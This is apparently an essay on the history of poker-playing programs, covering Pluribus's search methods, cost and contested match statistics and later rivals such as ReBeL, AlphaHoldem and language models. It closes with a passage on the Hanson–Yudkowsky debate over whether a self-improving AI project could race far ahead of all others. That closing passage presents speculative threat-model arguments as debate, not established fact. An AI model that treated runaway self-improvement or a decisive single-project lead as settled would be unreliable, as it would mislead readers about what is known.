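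The program got the same effect by shrinking its totals every ten minutes, first to 1/2 of their value, then to 2/3, then to 3/4, and so on. After three such steps, the amounts added in the first ten minutes have been multiplied by 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, those from the second ten minutes by 1/2, and those from the third by 3/4, so the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. The program stopped doing this after 400 minutes, when the benefit no longer justified the time the multiplication took. Brown and Sandholm suspect that Linear CFR made the calculation about three times faster, based on tests on parts of the two-player game.

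Pluribus probably gained another factor of two by skipping hopeless actions in 95 percent of rounds, a refinement of the method in Libratus. Skipping them helps more at a table of six, where good players fold most hands immediately and play rarely reaches much of the game.

Pluribus's blueprint is much coarser than Libratus's. It keeps all starting hands separate, but from the flop on it sorts the cards into only 200 groups per round. On the flop, each group covers an average of 6,434 distinct situations, all of which Libratus kept separate. A rough blueprint is enough because Pluribus normally plays from it only before the flop and uses search after that.

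### Why a position at the search limit has no fixed value

Libratus searched only when it could calculate to the end of the hand. The number of ways the rest of a hand can play out grows exponentially with the number of players, so Pluribus has to stop its searches on the flop before the end of the hand and estimate the value of the situations where it stops.

Brown and Sandholm use Rock-Paper-Scissors to explain the difficulty. Player 1 picks a move in secret, and player 2 then replies. A program playing for player 1 looks one move ahead and needs a value for the position after each move. In equilibrium, player 2 plays each reply a third of the time, so the positions after Rock, Paper and Scissors are all worth zero. By these values, always playing Rock is as good as anything else. But the values are correct only while player 1 keeps mixing the three moves, because if player 1 always plays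 Rock, player 2 can switch to always playing Paper, and the position after Rock is then worth −1.

Brown and Sandholm thought DeepStack's value networks would take too much computation for six players, because training them requires solving a huge number of examples and each additional player adds another range.

Their alternative was to add one more decision at the search limit. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, player 2 would choose at that point between always playing Rock, always playing Paper and always playing Scissors. Player 2 can't see player 1's move, so the choice has to be the same whichever move it was. If player 1 always plays Rock, player 2 can choose "always Paper" and win. The only strategy that none of the three choices can beat is to play each move a third of the time, so the search finds the equilibrium.

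*Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games*, the 2018 paper that introduced the idea, proves that it works in two-player zero-sum games. The proof assumes the opponent can choose among every possible strategy for the rest of the game, which is infeasible in poker. A few options are enough in practice, partly because the opponent chooses separately in each situation they can tell apart. With ten options in each of 100 such situations, the opponent has 10¹⁰⁰ combined strategies.

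### Four ways to continue

Pluribus gives each player four options at the limit:

- the blueprint itself
- the blueprint with every probability of folding multiplied by five
- the blueprint with every probability of calling multiplied by five
- the blueprint with every probability of raising multiplied by five

After multiplying, the program rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. For example, if the blueprint folds 25 percent of the time, calls 50 percent and raises 25 percent, the fold-biased version folds 62.5 percent of the time, calls 25 percent and raises 12.5 percent. Players may also mix the four options, and no player sees what the others have chosen. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives the number of options as five, but the paper and its supplement both give it as four.

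Suppose three players are still in the hand on the flop. Pluribus works through the possible betting until the turn card is due, or until just after the second raise if that comes sooner. Each player then picks one of four continuations, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and Pluribus estimates the value of a combination by simulating the rest of the hand. CFR chooses the continuations along with the bets. If Pluribus tries a strategy that bluffs too much on the flop, its simulated opponents can switch to the continuation that calls more, which makes the bluffs unprofitable.

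In Pluribus, the searching player gets the same four options as everyone else. In Modicum, the two-player program of 2018, only the opponent could choose, while the searcher had to continue with the blueprint. That is sound in theory, but it made the simulated opponent stronger than the searcher, so Modicum played too defensively.

Pluribus solves to the end of the hand on the turn and river, or on a flop that only two players see. It keeps every combination of cards separate in the current round and groups them in later rounds. Like DeepStack, it computes a strategy for every pair of cards it might hold before it acts with the pair it has.

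Pluribus estimates its opponents' ranges by assuming that they have played as it would have in their seats. This method, called unsafe solving, has risks, but Brown and Sandholm chose it partly because it runs about four times faster at a six-player table, where the program can ignore the many hands that players would already have folded. To limit the risks, Pluribus always starts the search from the beginning of the current betting round instead of from the latest bet, so the opponents in the calculation can change what they did earlier in the round. If a real opponent makes an off-tree bet, Pluribus adds that bet to its model and solves the round again from the start. Before the flop, it usually rounds such bets, and it searches only if the raise is more than $100 from every size in the blueprint and at most four players remain.

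The resulting style surprised some of its opponents. Pluribus often makes donk bets, which means calling in one round and then opening the betting in the next. Most professionals consider this a mistake. Like them, Pluribus generally avoids limping, which means just calling the big blind instead of raising or folding. It tried limping early in self-play and gradually stopped, except in the small blind, where the player has already put in half of the big blind.

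None of this comes with a guarantee for six players. Brown and Sandholm also didn't measure how much each part of the design contributed, because that would have taken far too many hands against people.

### What it cost

Pluribus computed its blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server, without graphics cards. This took 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Libratus's blueprint alone had taken about 6 million core hours, almost 500 times as many, and generating the training examples for DeepStack's turn network had taken about 1.5 million. During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors and took between 1 and 33 seconds for each search.

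The $144 covers only the final run. It leaves out the earlier versions of Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm relied on when they picked the bet sizes by hand, choosing those the earlier versions had tended to use. It also leaves out years of work on the code that Pluribus took over from Carnegie Mellon's previous programs. Still, anyone with the finished design could have repeated the computation for less than the price of a graphics card. Brown and Sandholm attribute most of the saving to the search. They estimate that stopping the search at a depth limit cut the computing and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

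### Two experiments

In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days at tables with five professionals. Pluribus won 47.7 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25.0. In Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, Brown said that elite professionals hope to beat weaker players by roughly this margin.

In the second experiment, one human played against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson, who won the main event of the World Series of Poker in 2000, and Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles, played 5,000 hands each. The copies couldn't team up against them, because Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents and isn't told who they are. The two men lost an average of 32.7 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 14.9.

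Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best six-player cash-game player in the world, took the same test after the paper was finished. Facebook AI (2019) reports that he lost only 5 mbb per hand.

| Test | Hands | Pluribus's margin (mbb per hand) | Standard error | One-tailed p | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| Five copies, one professional | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
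| – Elias alone | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| – Ferguson alone | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 | 0.21 |
| Loeliger (later) | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

Brown and Sandholm published the one-tailed p-values for the first four rows. The two-tailed p-values are twice as large. Both of Loeliger's p-values can be calculated from his margin and standard error.

#### One tail or two

A one-tailed test measures how often luck alone would make Pluribus look at least this good, while a two-tailed test also counts equally large losses. To reach the usual 5 percent level, a result has to be 1.645 standard errors above zero in a one-tailed test, or 1.96 standard errors from zero in a two-tailed test. With a standard error of 25.0, Pluribus would need to win 41 mbb per hand to pass the one-tailed test and 49 to pass the two-tailed test. It won 47.7, so it passes the one-tailed test and narrowly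 misses the two-tailed threshold.

The main experiment's result is statistically significant only under a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than a two-tailed test. The choice is defensible, since the question was whether Pluribus would win. The 95 percent interval runs from a loss of about 1 mbb per hand to a gain of about 97, so the result is consistent with both an even contest and a very large advantage for Pluribus.

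The players accidentally played 13 extra hands, which Brown and Sandholm rightly left out because they had asked for 10,000. Including them would have raised the win rate to 50.9 mbb per hand and made the result significant on a two-tailed test, assuming the standard error stayed about the same. The 13 hands earned Pluribus about 33 big blinds in total, so one fairly large pot could have decided whether the result passed that test. Facebook AI gives the p-value as 0.021 instead of the paper's 0.028. A win rate of 50.9 would produce 0.021, so the company may have included the extra hands.

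The second experiment passes either test. Pluribus finished 1.91 standard errors ahead in the first experiment and 2.19 in the second. If it had no edge in either format, luck would produce a combined result this good only about once in 500 tries. Pluribus was therefore very probably better than the professionals as a group, though the statistical evidence is weaker than Libratus had from its 120,000 hands, and it doesn't show that Pluribus was better than each of them. *SpinGPT* (2025), a paper on a poker-playing language model, notes that one top professional "finished roughly even". Loeliger's interval runs from a loss of about 25 mbb per hand to a gain of about 15. A player exactly as good as Pluribus would expect to break even against five copies of it, so his result is consistent with being its equal.

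### The chips Pluribus actually lost

In the published hands from the main experiment, Pluribus lost more chips than it won. Paterson and Sanders (2025) point this out in *Playing the Player* and call the result "contentious". They also note that the claim of victory relies on AIVAT, the method for subtracting luck that Alberta had used to score DeepStack.

The individual results in the paper's supplement point the same way. They use a simpler correction, which adjusts only for the strength of everyone's private cards. Weighting each human's win rate by the number of hands they played puts the five humans at the table ahead by about 73 mbb per hand combined, so by this measure Pluribus lost about 73 mbb per hand.

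The loss of 73 mbb per hand is weaker evidence against Pluribus than it seems. Brown and Sandholm report that AIVAT cut the variance of the results by a factor of about nine, so the standard error without it would be about three times as large, or 75 mbb per hand. With that much variance, a program with a true edge of 48 mbb per hand would lose over 10,000 hands about a quarter of the time. The gap between −73 and +48 is larger than one would expect, but luck would produce a gap that large perhaps one time in ten.

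Paterson and Sanders also wrongly claim that AIVAT scores how closely Pluribus followed a perfect version of its own strategy. AIVAT's corrections average zero, so a program that plays badly still gets a bad score. Paterson and Sanders's complaint that 10,000 hands are too few is fair for raw chip counts, but with AIVAT's correction the sample is worth about 90,000 uncorrected hands. They are also promoting a rival program, Patrick, which won money at one of the lowest stakes online.

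DeepStack and Libratus both finished well ahead in actual chips, but Pluribus's main result would disappear without the AIVAT adjustment. Kim and Sandholm used the Pluribus hands to show that fitted estimates can mislead, but there is no sign that anyone fitted the estimates in 2019. The obvious source for them then was a strategy computed before play began. Outsiders can at least examine the raw record, and *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) cites a public program for reading it.

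### Thirteen names, but mostly five players

The pool for the main experiment contained 13 professionals who had each won at least $1 million. It included all four of Libratus's opponents, along with Seth Davies, Michael Gagliano, Anthony Gregg, Linus Loeliger, Greg Merson, Nicholas Petrangelo, Sean Ruane, Trevor Savage and Jacob Toole. Elias said in the university's announcement that Pluribus was playing some of the best players in the world.

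Five of the 13 players filled 70 percent of the human seats, and the least active took part in only 488 hands. The supplement identifies players only by letter, so readers can't tell how often Loeliger played, or how often the four who had faced Libratus did. Those four were known for the two-player game. In *Rational AI*, Haaf, Singh and colleagues (2021) analyzed the released hands, counted 67 sessions and suspected that some of the aliases were mislabelled.

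So the test was closer to a match against five or six regular players, with others joining occasionally, than to one in which 13 experts played equally often. As in Libratus's match, the p-value doesn't account for which players were chosen.

#### What the players stood to gain

Facebook put up $50,000 for the 13. A player whose adjusted win rate was X mbb per hand earned

$1 + $0.005 × X

for each hand, with X limited to between −120 and +120. That gave a range from $0.40 to $1.60. Any wins or losses beyond the limits went into a common pot that all the players shared.

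Paterson and Sanders object that people who can't lose their own money may gamble wildly, especially when they are behind. Brown and Sandholm had anticipated this and withheld all adjusted scores from the players until the experiment was over, so nobody knew whether they needed a lucky win to catch up. The formula also rewards each extra mbb equally, as a cash game does, except near the limits.

The small reward is a more serious problem. Playing better by 50 mbb per hand earned a player 25 cents a hand, compared with $5 in a real game with a $100 big blind. AIVAT also can't be used to score individual humans, so their pay depended on the simpler correction. Under that method, even the most active player's win rate had a standard error of 86 mbb per hand. Much of the bonus therefore depended on luck, which gave the players less reason to concentrate. They played at home, usually at four tables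 at once, and later asked to play six.

In the second experiment, Ferguson and Elias each received $2,000, and whoever did better received another $2,000. A single prize can encourage gambling, but neither man knew who the other was or how he was doing. Ferguson won the extra money. Brown and Sandholm suggest he may have lost less than Elias partly because he tended to fold in difficult situations he didn't recognize.

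It is hard to know how much any of this mattered. Pride may have motivated Pluribus's opponents, and several said they enjoyed the challenge. But they had weaker reasons to look for flaws than Libratus's opponents, who had shared a larger prize and studied together. The organizers had also asked Pluribus's opponents not to mention the experiment to anyone while it was going on.

### Could the players have found a weakness?

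Programs have sometimes beaten people at first and lost once the people learned their habits. Facebook AI says that thousands of hands over several days gave the professionals "ample time" to learn Pluribus's. Pluribus played under a name that everyone knew, and its strategy, unlike Libratus's, stayed the same, so anything they learned early would still have been useful later in the match.

Brown and Sandholm respond to the worry about adaptation with a graph showing that the win rate stays fairly steady over the 12 days. The graph is weak evidence because the win rate over each half of the experiment, or 5,000 hands, has a standard error of about 35 mbb per hand, and the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 50. Pluribus's edge could have shrunk by its full 48 mbb from the first half to the second, and the change would still be less than one standard error.

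An earlier version had weaknesses. In *Pluribus*, a discussion thread about the paper, the online writer gwern quotes a press report in which Elias describes testing the program that spring. "You could find holes in the way it played," he said, such as bluffing too often. Brown and Sandholm changed and retrained it after hearing from him and others, and later he couldn't find any holes. So human experts helped debug Pluribus, even though it didn't learn from records of human games.

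Brown said that the professionals who played the final version found no weaknesses and didn't expect to find any with more time. But a commenter in the same thread said that one of the participants, speaking at an event in Vancouver, "didn't feel it was that strong" and thought it "definitely had holes". This account is second-hand, and the commenter doesn't describe the holes or claim that anyone made money from them.

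Haaf and colleagues raise a different possibility, that people play worse after a big win or loss. Using their model, they found that the humans played less rationally in the next hand. But they also found that Pluribus changed its style, which can't have been a reaction because Pluribus takes no account of earlier hands. Their result is therefore poor evidence that big wins and losses affected how the humans played.

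Further tests could have settled much of this. With 40,000 hands, the standard error would have fallen to 12.5 mbb, and an edge of 48 mbb would have been beyond reasonable doubt. But Brown told Scientific American in *Humans Fold* that the team was going to "close the books on poker" because "this was the final milestone." Nobody else could run Pluribus against new opponents or look for its flaws with a test like local best response, because Brown and Sandholm published only an outline of the algorithms. They said the full code could do harm in a game people play for money.

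## How long did any team's lead last?

In the two-player game, Alberta and Carnegie Mellon finished so close together that neither had much of a lead over the other. Their joint lead over everyone else lasted longer. The next clear win over a leading specialist seems to have come in July 2020, three and a half years after Libratus's match, and one of Libratus's two designers helped build the winning program. Other groups had strong programs by 2022, but they tested them mainly against other programs.

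It is harder to say how long Pluribus led in six-player poker. Later researchers mostly worked on two-player poker or other games, and nobody outside the project could play against Pluribus.

### ReBeL

Brown built ReBeL with three colleagues at Facebook. Like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, it learns by playing against itself and searches ahead during both training and play. AlphaZero needs every position to have a definite value, but a poker situation has no such value unless it includes the players' ranges. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* solves this problem with an imaginary referee.

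Suppose two players each get one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In a second version of the game, only a referee sees the cards. On their turn, players announce how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, which makes 156 probabilities. The referee then picks an action at random, using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Both players hear every announcement, so they can work out the same range for each player. The two games are strategically identical, but the second has no private information. A position in the second game consists of the public cards, the betting and both ranges, and has a definite value that a program can learn.

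ReBeL learned these values from situations that arose in its own play, whereas DeepStack had learned from randomly generated ones. Brown and his colleagues compare DeepStack's method to learning Go by placing stones at random. In a cut-down version of hold'em where betting starts in the third round, they found that a network trained on random situations learned nothing useful. DeepStack had been able to learn from random situations with the help of hand-designed card groups.

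Real opponents don't reveal how likely they are to choose each action, so ReBeL has to assume these probabilities. It stops CFR at a randomly chosen iteration and assumes that both players follow the strategies from that iteration. A single search can then produce a strategy as bad as always playing Rock in rock-paper-scissors, but this does no harm if it happens exactly as often as an equilibrium player would choose Rock. ReBeL therefore doesn't need the alternative payoffs that DeepStack and Libratus used to keep their new strategies safe.

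ReBeL beat Dong Kim, one of Libratus's four opponents, and the win was probably not due to luck, since the 95 percent interval for its margin runs from about 30 to 300 mbb per hand. By this test, ReBeL had reached the level reached in 2017, though it played only one person. Training it also took a lot of hardware, as Facebook used up to 128 machines, each with eight graphics cards, to generate the training data.

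### DeepStack's successor

DeepMind published *Student of Games* in December 2021. Six of DeepStack's ten authors worked on it, including Schmid, Moravčík and Bowling. The team wanted one algorithm for games with and without hidden information, and tested it on chess, Go, two-player hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive through London whose location is usually hidden.

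DeepStack searched a fixed number of actions ahead. Student of Games starts with a small tree of possibilities and extends it during the search, alternating between rounds of CFR and adding the continuations that look most relevant. It uses one network for the whole game and trains it through self-play, so it needs less poker knowledge than DeepStack did. The team still simplified the betting by limiting the program to one bet size in each hand, chosen at random between half the pot and the full pot.

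This generality came with weaker play in individual games. In Go, Student of Games won two of 400 games against a version of AlphaZero. In poker, it beat Slumbot by only 7 ± 3 mbb per hand over 3.1 million hands. The ± is a 95 percent interval in one part of the paper and one standard error in another, but the result is above zero either way.

Student of Games also won 434 mbb per hand from local best response (LBR) when LBR could only fold or call, almost the same as DeepStack had won. So five years after DeepStack's matches, much of the same team had a more general program that did about as well on this test. The paper reports no poker matches against people, so it doesn't show whether Student of Games would have beaten professionals by as much as DeepStack did.

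### Newcomers

*AlphaHoldem*, published in 2022 by Zhao, Yan and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes a program that uses neither CFR nor search. The program represents the cards as a stack of grids, with a row for each suit and a column for each rank, and the betting so far in a similar way. A neural network turns these grids directly into an action in about 3 milliseconds.

AlphaHoldem used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes a program more likely to repeat actions that earned more than expected. This is difficult in poker because a good bluff can lose 200 big blinds and a bad one can win. The team therefore limited how much a single result could change the network, using the chips each player had put into the pot as the limits. The program also practised against its strongest earlier versions instead of only its current self. In a shorter training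 run, this raised its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength used in chess, from 1,033 to 1,597.

Training took three days on one server with eight graphics cards. Zhao and colleagues put this at about 4,000 processor hours and 580 graphics-card hours, compared with roughly 1.5 million processor hours and 13,000 graphics-card hours for DeepStack.

AlphaHoldem's results are less impressive than its efficiency. It clearly beat Slumbot, by 112 ± 16 mbb per hand (margins are given with 95 percent intervals). Zhao and colleagues also tested it against their institute's copy of DeepStack, where its margin was 17 ± 22. They say it won "with statistical significance", but the interval includes zero, so the result is compatible with an even match. Its margin against four professionals was 10 ± 65 over 10,000 hands, so it could have been considerably better or worse than they were.

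AlphaHoldem may also be easy to exploit. *Student of Games* trained three standard reinforcement-learning methods on Leduc hold'em, the six-card toy game. The best was exploitable for 78 mbb per hand, and the other two for about 900 and 1,300. AlphaHoldem uses a more refined method related to the best of the three, but in a vastly larger game, and its designers judged it by its match results.

The other important newcomer is GTO Wizard AI, a program from a company that sells tools for studying poker. GTO stands for "game-theory optimal", the players' term for an equilibrium strategy. The program combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with neural networks and calculates its strategy during play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that it beat Slumbot in 2022 by 194 ± 41 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands, and concludes that it is the strongest program for no-limit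 hold'em.

The table shows why a match against Slumbot can't establish that.

| Program | Date | Margin over Slumbot (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Modicum | 2018 | 11 ± 5 |
| ReBeL | July 2020 | 45 ± 5 |
| Supremus | July 2020 | 176 ± 44 |
| Student of Games | December 2021 | 7 ± 3 |
| DecisionHoldem | January 2022 | more than 730 |
| AlphaHoldem | 2022 | 112 ± 16 |
| GTO Wizard AI | 2022 | 194 ± 41 |

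These margins don't reliably measure strength, because Slumbot's flaws distort them and the programs played different versions of it over several years. Student of Games has the smallest margin of the seven, and ReBeL is in the lower half even though it beat Kim. *DecisionHoldem* reports a margin nearly four times that of GTO Wizard AI.

Researchers used Slumbot because they had few alternatives. The Annual Computer Poker Competition ended in 2018, according to Provost and colleagues, and Slumbot's author, Eric Jackson, opened the program to outside challengers over the internet in 2021. DeepStack, Libratus and ReBeL were never available this way.

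The length of the two-player lead depends on the test. It was three and a half years if the next team had to beat a leading specialist, but the program that did so was ReBeL, so Brown had in effect overtaken his own earlier program. GTO Wizard AI is the best candidate for a program of similar strength from outside the two original teams, which would make the lead about five years. However, its published match against Slumbot isn't enough to prove that it had reached Libratus's level.

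Both figures are probably too long, because a program can be good enough well before somebody tests it and reports the result. The paper describing GTO Wizard AI's 2022 match, for example, is dated March 2026. Human players have also improved, because professionals now study with programs of this kind. A copy of Libratus might therefore win less from today's specialists than it did from the four in Pittsburgh.

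### The six-player game

None of the seven programs in the table has a published result against professionals in six-player games. Provost and colleagues say that GTO Wizard AI can play with more than two players, but they report only two-player matches. Pluribus may therefore still have the best published six-player result more than seven years after its matches, though a better program could exist without published results.

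Pluribus was so cheap to train that computing cost can't have deterred rivals. AlphaZero, by comparison, used more than 5,000 of Google's specialized processors, according to Fortune (2019).

Secrecy mattered more, because a rival would have had to work without Pluribus's code. But other groups had rebuilt DeepStack without its code, and a determined team could have done the same with Pluribus. That team would still have needed opponents, and Provost and colleagues point out that top professionals expect to be paid about as much as they could earn at high-stakes tables, and that a match can take weeks to produce a statistically clear result.

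A second team would also have had less to gain, since it would only have replicated Pluribus's result. The six-player game offered little to researchers interested in theory. The guarantees for ReBeL and Student of Games hold only for two-player zero-sum games, and *Student of Games* stayed with two players partly because an equilibrium is less meaningful when there are more.

The best explanation for the gap seems to be that a convincing match was expensive and coming second brought little reward. Withholding the code raised the cost further. If this is right, Pluribus's long lead was due more to a lack of competition than to an advantage that others couldn't match.

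### Where the researchers went

The people best placed to challenge the three programs were mostly their builders, who moved on to other work. Brown stayed at Facebook for some years and turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances. In 2022 he and his colleagues presented Cicero, which combined strategic reasoning with a language model and played the full game, including the negotiations, at a human level. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on language models that reason at length before answering.

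Sandholm stayed at Carnegie Mellon and founded two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, to apply strategic reasoning in business and defence. He hasn't left poker entirely. His 2026 paper with Kim on the pitfalls of AIVAT used hands that Pluribus played.

DeepMind opened an office in Edmonton in 2017, a few months after the DeepStack paper, and several of the Alberta researchers joined it. The office closed in 2023. The group then scattered, as the author list of *Student of Games* shows. All 13 authors give Google DeepMind as an affiliation, but 11 also list another employer or institute. Schmid, Moravčík and Rudolf Kadlec were at EquiLibre Technologies, a start-up in Prague. Five others, including Burch and Waugh, were at Sony AI, and Bowling was at the University of Alberta and its partner institute Amii.

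So the two groups that had competed at poker for a decade no longer existed in their old form. Much of their expertise had moved to companies with little reason to enter a poker match.

### Private programs

Anyone who wants to make money from a strong poker program has a reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would warn opponents and poker sites. Such a program would earn the most at tables with more than two players, where most people play. In 2024 Bloomberg reported on Russian operators who ran bots at online tables for profit. Such programs might be as good as Pluribus, but their profits don't prove it, because a bot can make money just by beating the people at its own table by more than the site's fees. Most of those people are far weaker than the professionals Pluribus faced.

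Facebook didn't release ReBeL's poker code, partly because people could use it to cheat. Earlier superhuman programs generally assumed a fixed number of chips or particular bet sizes, and retraining them for other amounts took too long to be useful during a real game. ReBeL could work out a strategy for any stack and any bet in seconds.

GTO Wizard now offers much the same flexibility to people who want to study the game. Its program handles any stack size, tournaments, and the fees that poker sites charge. It is a learning tool rather than a bot that plays unaided at an online table, and the company has also kept its code private. Still, Facebook's decision delayed commercial use of this ability only briefly.

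### Language models

Unlike dedicated poker programs, general language models were not built to play the game, though they were trained on a great deal of text about it. Provost and colleagues had a range of them play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, using AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. Each model received a written account of the hand so far and had to name an action, without a calculator or any other tool.

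In a later experiment, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave language models extra help. Experienced players among the authors wrote a library of advice for about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand. At each decision, an ordinary program selects the relevant advice and rules out actions it classifies as unreasonable. The language model then chooses from the remaining actions.

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (mbb per hand) |
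|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert advice | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert advice | −80 ± 29 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | −132 ± 25 |
| GPT-5.3 alone | −160 ± 30 |
| Slumbot, in 2022 | −194 ± 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | −308 ± 45 |
| Folding whenever possible | −646 ± 33 |
| GPT-4 alone | −1,362 ± 256 |
| Always checking or calling | −2,411 ± 262 |

GPT-4 lost about twice as much as a player who folds at every opportunity. Less than three years later, GPT-5.3, a general-purpose model, did about as well against GTO Wizard AI as Slumbot, the last champion of the computer competition, which took years to build for this one game. The difference between GPT-5.3 and Slumbot is well within the margin of error, and the language models may have faced a stronger version of GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did in 2022.

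The comparison also makes the language models look stronger than they are because GTO Wizard AI plays a fixed approximation of an equilibrium and doesn't adjust to punish predictable play. GPT-5.3 is predictable. When the other player raises before the flop, it reraises only with its very best cards and calls with almost everything else, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. Provost and colleagues found that the models tend to look for the best action with the cards they hold and seem to ignore the other hands they could be holding, a mistake that DeepStack and Libratus avoided by design.

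The models also misread their cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits wrong in about 2 percent of hands, for example by treating two hearts as cards of different suits. Li and colleagues describe a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a four with two more fours on the table, but reasoned as if it had a king and queen with no pair.

Expert advice cut the losses of the three models tested in *PokerSkill* by 49 to 61 percent. The paper's title calls the result "expert-level", which is generous for a program that still loses more than 50 mbb per hand, a margin professionals consider sizable, though its opponent is exceptionally strong. The title also says that the method works without solvers, but this is true only during play, because the experts who wrote the advice had learned from solvers.

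Playing this way is slow and expensive. GPT-5.4 took 636 hours to play 5,000 hands, or nearly eight minutes per hand, and this cost $1,915, about 13 times as much as training Pluribus. The published figures date from March and May 2026, and newer models may well do better.

Language models have also made it easier to build ordinary poker programs. In November 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Sequoia Capital and the trading firm Citadel Securities held a national poker bot contest for students, with a $100,000 grand prize. Abhishek Malani, the Sequoia partner who proposed it, told Sreedhar (2026, *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard*) that AI can now write most code, so the contest was meant to reward creativity and a sense of which problems to work on.

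### Stratego

Some of the ideas and people from the poker projects reappeared in work on Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. A player can arrange the pieces in about 10³³ ways, so a program can't consider every arrangement as DeepStack did with its opponent's possible cards.

DeepMind presented DeepNash, a Stratego program, in 2022. It learned through self-play and did not search during the game. *Student of Games* described its performance as human-level. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepNash did not reach the level of the best players and that the team's own program, Ataraxos, was the first to do so. The Ataraxos work later appeared in *Nature*.

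Ataraxos also learned by playing 163 million games against itself. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica, a second neural network predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. The program can then search through a selection of plausible arrangements. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand dollars and contrast this with earlier game projects that spent millions.

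Their opponent was Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. If the two had been equally likely to win each decisive game, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 only about once in 3,900 such matches. Twenty games were enough because luck plays a much smaller part than in poker. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* reports that the program kept a fixed strategy throughout, which Niemeijer knew, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. As with ReBeL's match against Kim, though, the evidence comes from one opponent.

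Ataraxos did not play DeepNash, so nobody has measured the gap between them directly. Ataraxos's result against Niemeijer is strong evidence that it is the better program.

Both Stratego programs had links to the poker teams. Burch, of the DeepStack team, co-wrote the DeepNash paper. Samuel Sokota, the first author of the Ataraxos paper, had earlier published with Burch, Schmid and Bowling, and his co-author Hengyuan Hu had published with Brown.

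## Does the poker case count against the idea that one AI project will pull far ahead?

Alberta and Carnegie Mellon reached the same goal within weeks of each other, which suggests that rival AI projects tend to stay close together. In a series of blog posts in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether this would hold for much more capable systems. The posts were later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

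### What Yudkowsky and Hanson expected

Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to redesign itself could use each improvement to find the next. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on k, the average number of further reactions that each reaction sets off. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two improvements. If k is even slightly above 1, the series keeps growing. Yudkowsky noted that output in a sphere of plutonium can double in a tenth of a second when k is 1.0006.

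In his argument, insights matter earlier, when people are building the AI. He thought that intelligence depends mainly on a system's basic design, or architecture, and that "architecture is mostly about deep insights". A small group with the right insights could therefore build such an AI without a huge stock of inherited knowledge, but the decisive lead would come from what the AI did next. In the scenario he feared most, the programmers have only partial insight and the machine's speed makes up for what they lack.

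He also argued that the gains would stay with one project, because AI systems with different designs can't easily exchange what they have learned. Two programs that see an apple for the first time will each form their own internal concept of it, as if in different languages. Researchers copy a few good algorithms from each other, he wrote, but most new programs learn everything else from scratch.

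Hanson thought useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used either. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating an industry. Hanson expected AI developers to settle on common standards, as other industries do. He thought groups that shared improvements would then usually beat loners who started from scratch.

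### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in October 2017, after DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and became superhuman in three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence for his side. He understood Hanson to mean that a single laboratory should not pull far ahead, because it would need components from many other companies. AlphaGo Zero was simple, but other groups could not quickly build their own. Yudkowsky attributed this to Google's special processors, DeepMind's expertise, or both.

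Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another of the powerful general tools that computer science produces from time to time. He had never denied that such tools exist, but he doubted that one small system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the whole economy. In an earlier exchange about Go, he had accepted that a small, secretive team can make a big advance in a single product. He asked for a dataset of many software projects to see whether AI advances were unusually large and general.

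Neither man seems to have brought poker into the debate, and it is hard to find anyone else who has. Yudkowsky's essay came out almost nine months after Libratus's win but doesn't mention it.

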